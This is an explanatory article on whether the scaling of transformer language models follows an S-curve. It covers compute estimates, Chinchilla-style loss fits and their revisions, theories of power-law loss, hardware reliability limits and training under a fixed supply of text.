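# Whether scaling transformer language models follows an S-curve, and the engineering limits of very large training systems

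## What it means to say that scaling follows an S-curve

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means training larger models on more text with more computation. A common view is that scaling follows an S-curve, a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. Some people apply this to a model's prediction errors, others to its test scores, and others to the general pace of progress from year to year, and these need not level off together. A separate engineering question is how large a training system can grow before it becomes too complex to run efficiently.

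### Transformers and how developers train them

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and the feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

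Parameters are the numbers inside the layers that training adjusts. Most of them are in large matrices that multiply the tokens' lists. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for an ordinary transformer: the number of parameters is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width (the length of each token's list). With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, that comes to 1.5 billion, a large model at the time. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so the rule would give it 38 billion parameters, but it has 1.6 trillion. Most of the difference comes from its mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which a layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks. Each token passes through only a few of these networks, so it uses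 only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters.

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model learns to predict text. At each position in the training text, it outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The loss is the average error of these predictions. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

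Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model generates answers to problems, and a checker gives each answer a reward. The checker might run the code for a programming problem, or compare the result with a known solution for a math problem. Training then makes the kinds of answer that succeeded more likely.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a transformer with N parameters that trains on D tokens, a short formula gives a good estimate:

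C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting the operations needed to train on one token with one matrix. If the matrix has n parameters, multiplying the token's list of numbers by it takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2n operations. This is the forward pass, which is all a model needs to make a prediction. Learning also requires a backward pass, which has two parts. The program calculates how the loss would change if the matrix's inputs changed, which the layers below need, and how the loss would change with each of the matrix's parameters. Each calculation takes another 2n operations, so the total is 6n. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper about models for Earth-observation data, gives this breakdown. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reached the same figure by counting two operations per parameter in the forward pass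 and multiplying by three to account for the backward pass.

The formula leaves out the computation attention uses to compare each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long; in a model of width 1,600, it would have added about 5% to the computation in the forward pass. By their formula, an ordinary transformer as wide as DeepSeek's would use as much computation on these comparisons as on everything else once the text reached about 86,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 avoids much of this computation by compressing the earlier text and, in some layers, attending to only a selection of it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the true multiplier and uses 6 as its baseline.

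For an MoE model, N must count only the parameters that each token uses. If a model the size of DeepSeek's, with 49 billion active parameters, were trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula would give about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters instead would overstate the compute by a factor of 33.

Compute is counted differently for RL because the model must generate its own training text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each answer, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6 operations per parameter per token to update the model. The total is about 10 operations per parameter for each token of each answer, and the method samples several answers to each problem. "Compute" on the horizontal axis of a graph may therefore refer to different work depending on the stage of training.

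### Exponential, power-law and logistic growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With a starting value a and a doubling time T, the formula is

y = a × 2^(t/T)

People quote Moore's law, a rule about how fast computer chips improve, with a doubling time of either one year or 18 months. Over ten years, a quantity that starts at 1 passes 1,000 if it doubles every year, but reaches only about 100 if it doubles every 18 months. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) uses this difference to show how imprecise the law is.

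In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

y = a × x^b

Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss or performance from its size, data or training compute, are usually power laws or build on them. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, the exponent for compute was about −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 after one tenfold increase and to 2.38 after a second. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. According to the formula alone, returns diminish from the start but never reach zero.

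Logistic growth has a ceiling K. Its formula is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time at which the curve is halfway up and r sets how steep it is. With K = 100, r = 1 and t₀ = 5, the curve stands at 0.7 at time 0, at 4.7 at time 2, at 50 at time 5 and at 99.3 at time 10. Early on it is hard to tell from an exponential. An exponential with the same start and the same initial growth rate would stand at 4.9 at time 2, a gap that ordinary noise in the measurements could hide, but by time 5 it would have reached 99, twice the logistic value. Someone who sees only the early stretch can fit either formula and will learn almost nothing about where the ceiling is.

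All three shapes change with the axes. A power law drawn on ordinary axes drops steeply and then seems to go flat, and a reader may mistake the flat part for a plateau. The same numbers form a straight line on two logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten. Changing the axes can also hide an S-curve. Suppose a test score is 1 with 0.01 units of compute, 9 with 0.1, 50 with 1, 91 with 10 and 99 with 100. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these scores form an S-curve. On an ordinary compute axis, the slow start disappears and the curve shows diminishing returns throughout, since the first unit of compute brings 50 points, the next nine bring 41, and the next ninety bring 8.

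The curve looks different again when loss is plotted against time instead of compute. If developers quadruple their training compute every year, a loss that follows the power law above falls by about 7% every year. Each extra operation still reduces the loss by less than the one before, but the yearly percentage reduction stays constant, though only as long as someone pays for the quadrupling.

### Four claims that share a name

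When people say that scaling follows an S-curve, they may be making any of the following claims.

| What levels off | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Where a ceiling could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average error in predicting the next token | Training compute | The unpredictable part of text |
| Test score | Share of questions answered correctly | Training compute | The end of the scale, at 100% |
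| RL reward | Average reward on a set of problems | RL compute | The maximum reward, or the limits of the model and the RL method |
| Capability | A measure of what the best models can do | Calendar time | Money, chips, data or ideas running short |

The claim about loss has the longest record of measurement. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in training compute over more than seven orders of magnitude, and they saw no sign of a bend at the upper end. They added that the curve must eventually flatten because loss cannot fall below zero. It should flatten above zero, at the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. These results are now dated, since their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the total in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and later researchers have fitted formulas with a term for the irreducible loss.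 A power law that falls towards a floor levels off, but it is not an S-curve because it has no slow start. The distinction matters because an S-curve also implies that a period of fast improvement has a recognisable end.

Even the choice of formula is partly a matter of judgement. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed how researchers fit scaling laws and found that they use different equations, training set-ups and methods of optimizing the fit. Any of these differences can change a study's conclusions. Earlier studies disagreed, for instance, about how many training tokens to use per parameter.

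Test scores cannot go above 100%. On a hard test, weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near the top, so the scores of a series of models that runs from weak to strong will tend to trace an S, however the loss changes. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, only the other two can show that another model is better. Scores may therefore level off because of the test rather than the models.

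RL reward often has a fixed maximum too, because a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one cannot give an average above 1. The curve may level off below that maximum if the model never finds a right answer to some of the problems, because it then has no successes on them to learn from. Either way, the ceiling applies to one set of problems, one starting model and one training method, and changing any of them produces a new curve.

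Most people outside the field care about capability over calendar time, and the claim that it follows an S-curve is the loosest of the four. One measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This measure has no built-in maximum. Over a year, compute also grows, data changes and methods improve. Progress could therefore stall because budgets stopped growing, even if the scaling law for loss still held perfectly. It could also continue after a particular method levelled off, if developers had found another.

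### The S-curve in the study of technology

The S-curve idea came from that last possibility, one method taking over from another. Richard Foster, a senior partner at McKinsey, popularised it in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises his reasoning. At first, work on a new technology goes into experiments and failures, and measured performance hardly improves. Once firms have learned enough to use what they know, each unit of research brings large gains. Finally, the gains shrink as the technology approaches physical or architectural limits. Foster plotted performance against research effort, which is closer to training compute than to calendar time. In the usual picture, a rival technology starts out worse than the old one, improves along its own S-curve, and overtakes the old one as the old one's curve flattens.

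In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), the management scholar Clayton Christensen tested the usefulness of this picture on the history of computer disk drives. He found that newcomers had an advantage over established firms when an innovation was architectural, meaning that it changed how the parts of a drive fitted together, but not when it improved a single component. The analysis therefore depends heavily on whether a change counts as a new technology or an improvement to an old one. That distinction is just as hard to make for language models, where the number of curves someone sees depends on whether they treat pretraining and RL as separate technologies.

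Gans and colleagues point out that Foster's account is circular. It presents the S-curve as a fact of nature that managers should plan around, but explains the curve's shape by managers' own decisions to explore first and exploit later. They compare two electric-car companies that started from the same lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around the batteries of the day, with stations where drivers could swap empty batteries for full ones. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla kept developing the technology through an expensive early model, and lithium-ion battery costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. On this view, a plateau can come from how a firm chooses to use a technology, well before the technology reaches any physical limit.

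Other researchers doubted whether the S shape was common at all. Sood and Tellis (2004) examined performance data for 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, and in 2005 they reported that many technologies do not follow a single S-curve. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets. They compared eight existing models, including the exponential and the logistic, with a new one called "Step And Wait", in which performance stays flat for an irregular time and then jumps by an irregular amount. The new model gave better predictions than the traditional smooth curves. Technologies with long average waits also continued to improve in large steps, so a long standstill was poor evidence that a technology had stopped improving.

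This is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers a ceiling from a year or two of flat performance, but it doesn't settle much about language models. Sood and colleagues plotted performance against time, whereas Foster plotted it against effort, and a technology can stop improving for years because nobody is investing in it. Researchers can also deliberately train a series of language models of different sizes and measure each one, which gives scaling laws a kind of evidence that the historians of disk drives and batteries lacked.

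### When the method works but the machine does not

Anyone who plots a model's performance against training compute assumes that the operations can be carried out. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is best read as "logical compute", the work that the model requires, leaving aside most details of how machines perform it. If two clusters of chips completed the same 10²⁵ operations, the scaling law would predict the same loss for both, even if one took three times as long and used three times as much electricity. A training method may therefore keep improving the model as compute grows, even while the system that runs it becomes too complex to run efficiently.

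More compute cannot lower a model's loss below a certain limit. For example, if a sentence begins "The coin came up" and heads and tails are equally likely, the best possible model gives each a probability of one half, so its loss on that token is 0.69.

A different kind of limit comes from the training system. Most very large runs use synchronous training, in which all chips must finish each step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can halt the rest until the run restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. As an invented example, suppose a chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips then runs for about half an hour between failures. If each restart also takes half an hour, the cluster trains only half the time, even ignoring the work lost since the last checkpoint. With 200,000 chips, the cluster runs for about a quarter of an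 hour between failures and trains only a third of the time. Doubling the number of chips therefore increases the work done by only a third, and no number of chips could do more than twice the work of the original cluster. The cluster's output levels off even though the scaling law for loss hasn't changed. Unlike the limit set by the coin, this one would rise if engineers made restarts faster or chips more reliable.

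## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

Of the four claims, the one about loss is the easiest to check. Researchers usually describe their measurements with a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 models at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as power laws, and their sum is the reducible loss. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

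One estimate of E is 1.87, the loss a perfect predictor would have if about 6.5 tokens were always equally likely to come next. E depends on the text, so losses on different datasets are not comparable. The estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model that reaches it.

### The constants and their correction

Hoffmann and colleagues chose the constants that minimised the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss, with a penalty that kept a few odd runs from dominating the fit. The resulting formula visibly conflicted with their other methods of analysis, which favoured a larger model. For the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, the formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, which implies about 60 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues followed the other methods and used that budget to build Chinchilla,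 which had 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered much of the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. They concluded that the original constants matched the data poorly and that the reported error bars were far too narrow. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another set of constants, fitted to DeepMind's runs on C4, a public collection of web text. This fit assumes that α and β are equal. For Gopher's compute budget, it predicts that the best model has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly matching DeepMind's Chinchilla.

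| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | 34% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 521 | 0.35 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 33% |

The last column assumes that developers split compute between parameters and tokens to minimize loss. With a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by substituting C/6N for D and finding where the slope of the loss is zero. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so a small percentage increase in parameters would lower the loss as much as the matching decrease in tokens would raise it. If α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter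 is the same at every budget. With the original constants, it would roughly double with every thousandfold increase in compute.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had started this line of work two years earlier and reached a different answer. In their fit, the best number of parameters grew with training compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore have made the model 5.4 times as large but used only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter, which made it much too large for its training text by the newer standard.

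*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which favoured large models trained for few steps. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of it to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues used were small, so the omission distorted the trend.

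Kaplan's formulas also had no term for the irreducible loss, E. Liu points out in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that this biases the exponents. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage than its reducible part, so a power law fitted to the total has too small an exponent. Each tenfold increase in compute also cuts the total by a smaller percentage as the loss approaches E. Kaplan's fit gives a constant 11%, whereas the C4 constants give less than 3% at Chinchilla's scale.

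### What ten times the compute buys

The C4 constants make a convenient worked example. Because α and β are equal, the best model grows with the square root of compute, and so does the amount of text. Substituting both into the formula gives a law in compute alone:

L = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.176

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.176, or about two thirds. The following table covers training compute from one hundredth of Gopher's to 100 times Gopher's.

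| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 137 billion | 0.351 | 2.221 | |
| 5.76 × 10²² | 22 billion | 433 billion | 0.234 | 2.103 | 0.117 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.156 | 2.025 | 0.078 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.973 | 0.052 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 13.7 trillion | 0.069 | 1.938 | 0.035 |

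Each row increases compute by the same factor, and the loss falls by less at each step, without the slow start of an S-curve. If x is the logarithm of compute, the reducible loss is proportional to e^(−κx), whose second derivative is positive everywhere. The curve therefore always bends the same way and has no inflection point.

As compute goes to zero, the formula gives an infinite loss, but a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) uses an extended formula that cannot rise above such a baseline. A curve that starts flat at the baseline and ends flat at E has an S shape on a logarithmic axis. But the C4 formula doesn't reach 10.8 until compute is about ten billion times smaller than Gopher's, so the upper bend occurs only at the compute of toy models, far below that of any language model of practical interest.

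Each tenfold increase in compute still removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the diminishing returns in the table don't mean that a plateau is near. But halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, and halving it again takes 50 times more. Developers may decide that further gains aren't worth the money long before the curve is flat.

### Why the curve is a power law

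The formula only describes measurements, so it may fail outside the range researchers measured. An explanation of why the loss follows a power law would give some reason to expect the pattern to continue or to stop at a particular point.

One family of explanations attributes the shape of the loss curve to the text. Language contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones, and a model learns the common ones first. Suppose the k-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the first n patterns then misses a share of the text proportional to about 1/n, so learning ten times as many patterns reduces the error to about a tenth. On this view, the loss follows a power law because the pattern frequencies do, and the exponent is a property of the text. The blog survey *scaling laws* describes work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) that predicts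 the exponent for data from statistics of the text alone.

Liu emphasizes model design more, and divides the reducible loss into parts that come from width, depth and training time.

Width matters because a model represents far more concepts than its width would allow if each had its own direction. The concepts overlap and interfere with each other, which researchers call superposition. In the geometry Liu describes, doubling the width halves the error from this interference. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Liu and two colleagues at MIT tested this idea with a small artificial model in which they could control how much the concepts overlapped. With slight overlap, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies in the data did, as in the first family of explanations, but the frequencies hardly mattered once the overlap was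 strong. They then examined four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the overlaps shrank with width at the predicted rate.

According to Liu, adding layers reduces error less than it could because most layers do similar work and lower error mainly by averaging. Doubling the number of layers therefore halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

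The part of the loss that depends on training time comes from softmax, the function at the end of a transformer that turns scores into probabilities. In most contexts only a few tokens are plausible, so the model must learn to score them far above the rest. But as the probability of the right token approaches one, the training signal approaches zero, so learning slows. In Liu's analysis, this part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, which is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens.

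The number of parameters N grows with the depth times the square of the width. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parts of the loss that come from them together shrink as N^(−1/3). The part from training shrinks as D^(−1/3), so with the best split of compute between N and D, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). These exponents are close to the fitted ones in the tables above.

Liu tested the formula on about 200 of the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, choosing those with the lowest loss. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, against predictions of 1, 1 and one third. The uncertainty on the depth exponent was 0.3, small enough to rule out a rival prediction of 3 but not much more. The fit is good, but it is partly to the same data whose exponents the theory set out to explain. If Cagnetta and colleagues can predict an exponent from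 the text, and Liu can predict nearly the same one while ignoring most of the text's statistics, then matching the measured exponent doesn't show which theory is right.

The theory also bears on whether prediction error levels off above E. According to The Decoder, the MIT researchers say that scaling stops working once a model's width equals its vocabulary size, because every token could then have its own direction. That point is some way off, since even DeepSeek-V4's larger model is only about a seventh as wide as a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Liu later wrote that none of the three parts of the error levels off above zero at any finite scale. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns only the error from interference between tokens, which would disappear at that width while the errors from depth and training kept falling.

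Lu's idea of logical compute explains how progress can continue despite diminishing returns. Better chips, lower numerical precision and improved software all let a developer move further along the same curve with the same electricity. In Lu's example, the energy budget is constant and efficiency is assumed to double every two years. After ten years the accumulated compute is about 90 times its starting value, compared with 11 times without the doublings. With Lu's illustrative exponent of 0.063, the 90-fold increase removes 25% of the reducible loss and the 11-fold increase removes 14%. With the exponent from the worked example, the reductions are 55% and 34%.

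### How far the fits can be trusted

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) presents the scaling law mainly as a guide to dividing compute between parameters and data. It treats training with unlimited new text separately from training with limited text, because a formula fitted to one may not hold for the other. It also has a section, with a toy simulation, on how hard these laws are to fit in practice.

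The two fits to DeepMind's data illustrate the difficulty. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.94 and the corrected ones give 1.97, a difference of less than 2%. But the original constants put 0.25 of that loss above the floor, E, and the corrected ones put only 0.16 above it. Two formulas can agree closely on every existing model and still differ by about half on how much improvement remains. Estimates that use E to judge how close language models are to their limit are therefore very rough.

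The fitting method also affects the result. Another of DeepMind's methods fixes a compute budget, trains models of several sizes, and fits a parabola to their losses plotted against the logarithm of size, taking the lowest point as the best size. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* examines the weaknesses of this method. A parabola is symmetrical, but the loss formula gives a lopsided curve whenever α and β differ, so the lowest point can land in the wrong place. Other researchers often cannot check such choices. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers, of which 45 used a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

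OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, as Liu recounts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to small runs and finds that the formula's errors on larger runs grow as the gap in compute widens. This task is harder than OpenAI's because the formula has to predict the loss for any combination of model size and data, whereas OpenAI was predicting a single planned model from a series of smaller ones trained in the same way.

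### Small recent models and large older ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes a broader objection in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She points out that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, which suggests that size is a poor guide to quality. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023 with 180 billion.

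Size is only part of training compute, however, and Meta used far more text.

| | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1,875 | 19 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Loss given by the C4 formula | 2.07 | 1.98 |

Falcon had 22 times the parameters of the smaller model but only about five times the compute, so the comparison is less extreme than the parameter counts suggest. It still supports Hooker. The smaller model's extra training text doesn't explain the result, because the formula already accounts for that text and still predicts a lower loss for Falcon. If both developers had used the same text and methods, Falcon should have been the better model.

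The models Hooker compares were trained on different text with different methods, and the scaling law holds only when both stay fixed. Meta had better-filtered text and another year of improvements in training. Hooker also compares the models' performance on tests, which depends partly on training after pretraining. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, argues that better and broader data has driven most of the recent progress. Its evidence is that developers who fall behind catch up within months. They can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its hidden training tricks that way. The evidence is indirect, since rivals may also discover the same tricks independently.

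Hooker's example is a strong argument against judging models by compute alone, including models from different years. It does not show that extra compute has stopped helping when the training recipe stays the same. Meta also released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on about the same amount of text as the 8-billion-parameter model, and the larger model scored higher.

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 1,875 tokens per parameter, a figure that also appears in the blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question*, compared with Chinchilla's 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. By the C4 formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss as Llama 3 8B with about a fifth of the training compute, but it would have cost about four times as much to run per generated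 token. A developer who expects many users will therefore spend more on training to get the smaller model.

### Pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models still publish enough to estimate the models' pretraining compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest model in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models used close to the same compute as Falcon 180B did in 2023 but are far more capable. Some of that gain comes from the mixture-of-experts design and some from RL, so the comparison supports Hooker's point about methods but doesn't show how much each method contributed.

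The companies with the largest budgets disclose much less, so outsiders can make only rough estimates. *The sample efficiency black hole* puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, or GPT-5, released that August. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Under the formula, a tenfold increase would remove about a third of the reducible loss but only 2 or 3% of the total loss, so a modest improvement from a much more expensive model is roughly what the scaling law predicts.

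GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train it. *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5 (But GPT-6 Probably Won't)* (2025) attributes this to the returns from reinforcement learning (RL). Until recently, developers had used very little compute on RL compared with pretraining, so a large percentage increase in RL took little extra compute and brought large gains. Applying that much RL to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have needed more compute, more problems to train on and more time for experiments, while competitors were releasing models of their own. OpenAI could get a better model sooner by starting from a smaller one. Epoch expected training compute to rise again, because RL would soon use too much compute to be scaled up so easily and OpenAI was adding data centres.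 If this account is right, training compute fell because OpenAI spent its money where it would improve the model most, and the fall is not evidence that the loss curve had flattened.

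## What happens when the supply of text stops growing

The scaling law for loss assumes that a developer with more compute can also find more text. Once a developer has used all the available text, extra compute can only go into a larger model or into training on the same text again, and the loss then follows a different curve.

### How a fixed supply of text creates a floor

In the loss formula, the amount of text affects only the last term, B/D^β. When the number of tokens D stops growing, that term becomes a constant. Making the model larger still shrinks A/N^α towards zero, but the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

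Suppose a developer has 1.37 trillion tokens, roughly what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, and cannot get more. With the C4 constants, the data term stays at 0.078, so the predicted loss cannot fall below 1.947. The table compares this developer, who can only enlarge the model, with one who can also add text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, text fixed | Loss, text fixed | Fall from previous row | Loss, text unlimited |
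|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 2.025 | | 2.025 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 700 billion | 1.982 | 0.043 | 1.973 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁵ | 7 trillion | 1.963 | 0.019 | 1.938 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁶ | 70 trillion | 1.954 | 0.009 | 1.915 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁷ | 700 trillion | 1.950 | 0.004 | 1.900 |

The shortage of text hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in compute. With the fourth, a developer with fixed text lowers its loss by only 0.004, while a developer with a growing supply lowers it by 0.015. When α and β are equal, the best split of compute between model size and data makes the model term and the data term equal. A developer who runs out of text at that point can therefore remove at most half of the remaining reducible loss, however large its compute budget.

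This is a true plateau above E, though the curve is still not an S-curve. More text would lower the plateau, and ten times the tokens would bring it to 1.904.

### Training on the same text again

Developers can also train on the same text more than once, with each full pass called an epoch. In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. With compute held constant, training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as using an equal amount of new text, but further repetition helped less and less.

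The study modelled this by replacing the token count with a smaller, effective count. In slides on the subject, Lyu (2026) gives the formula for U different tokens and R epochs:

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15.4))]

Four epochs on the same text are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, ten are worth 7.8, and forty are worth 15.2. An unlimited number would be worth only 16.4. In the example above, endless repetition would make 1.37 trillion tokens count as about 22 trillion and lower the floor from 1.947 to 1.898. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the study's discount on the parameters of models that were large for their text.

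Later experiments exposed a larger problem with the formula, which implies that another epoch never does harm. A model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit, memorising the text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere, and its loss on new text rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the 2023 team had noticed such runs and left most of them out of its fit.

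*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^φ

P, δ, γ and φ are further constants that researchers fit to data. With a single epoch, R − 1 is zero and the penalty disappears. It grows with more epochs, a larger model or less text. The third term falls as R rises while the penalty increases, so adding compute through more epochs lowers the loss to a minimum and then raises it.

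Repetition can harm a model even when only part of its training text is repeated. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that repeating a medium-sized subset many times hurts more than repeating a large subset a few times or a tiny one a great many times. This is awkward for developers, who often want to train a model on their best documents more than once.

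### Experiments with ample compute and little text

Bryant and Liu note that most scaling laws come from runs in which text was plentiful and the model saw each token once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) instead describes the case in which the number of distinct tokens is fixed and compute is unlimited. Researchers can simulate this future shortage using little compute by limiting the text on which they train small models.

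Kim and colleagues at Stanford limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They first tried the usual approach of adding epochs and parameters, but it soon stopped working. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even with the number of epochs tuned for each size.

They then increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the customary one. With this change, larger models were better again, and the loss closely followed

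L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The formula gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters, 3.51 for 600 million and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. A model ten times larger still would gain only about 0.03. When Kim and colleagues repeated the fit with different random seeds, the estimated floor moved by up to 0.02, so the improvement still available from size was not much bigger than the noise. This is the plateau of the worked example, in measurements.

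The floor depends on the training method as well as the text. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose outputs are averaged. Each model had 300 million parameters and its own random starting values and order of text. Three models were enough to beat 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. The estimated floor as the number of models grows without limit was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when they chose the settings to suit a large ensemble. Their explanation is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful features in the text, whereas separately trained models pick up different ones.

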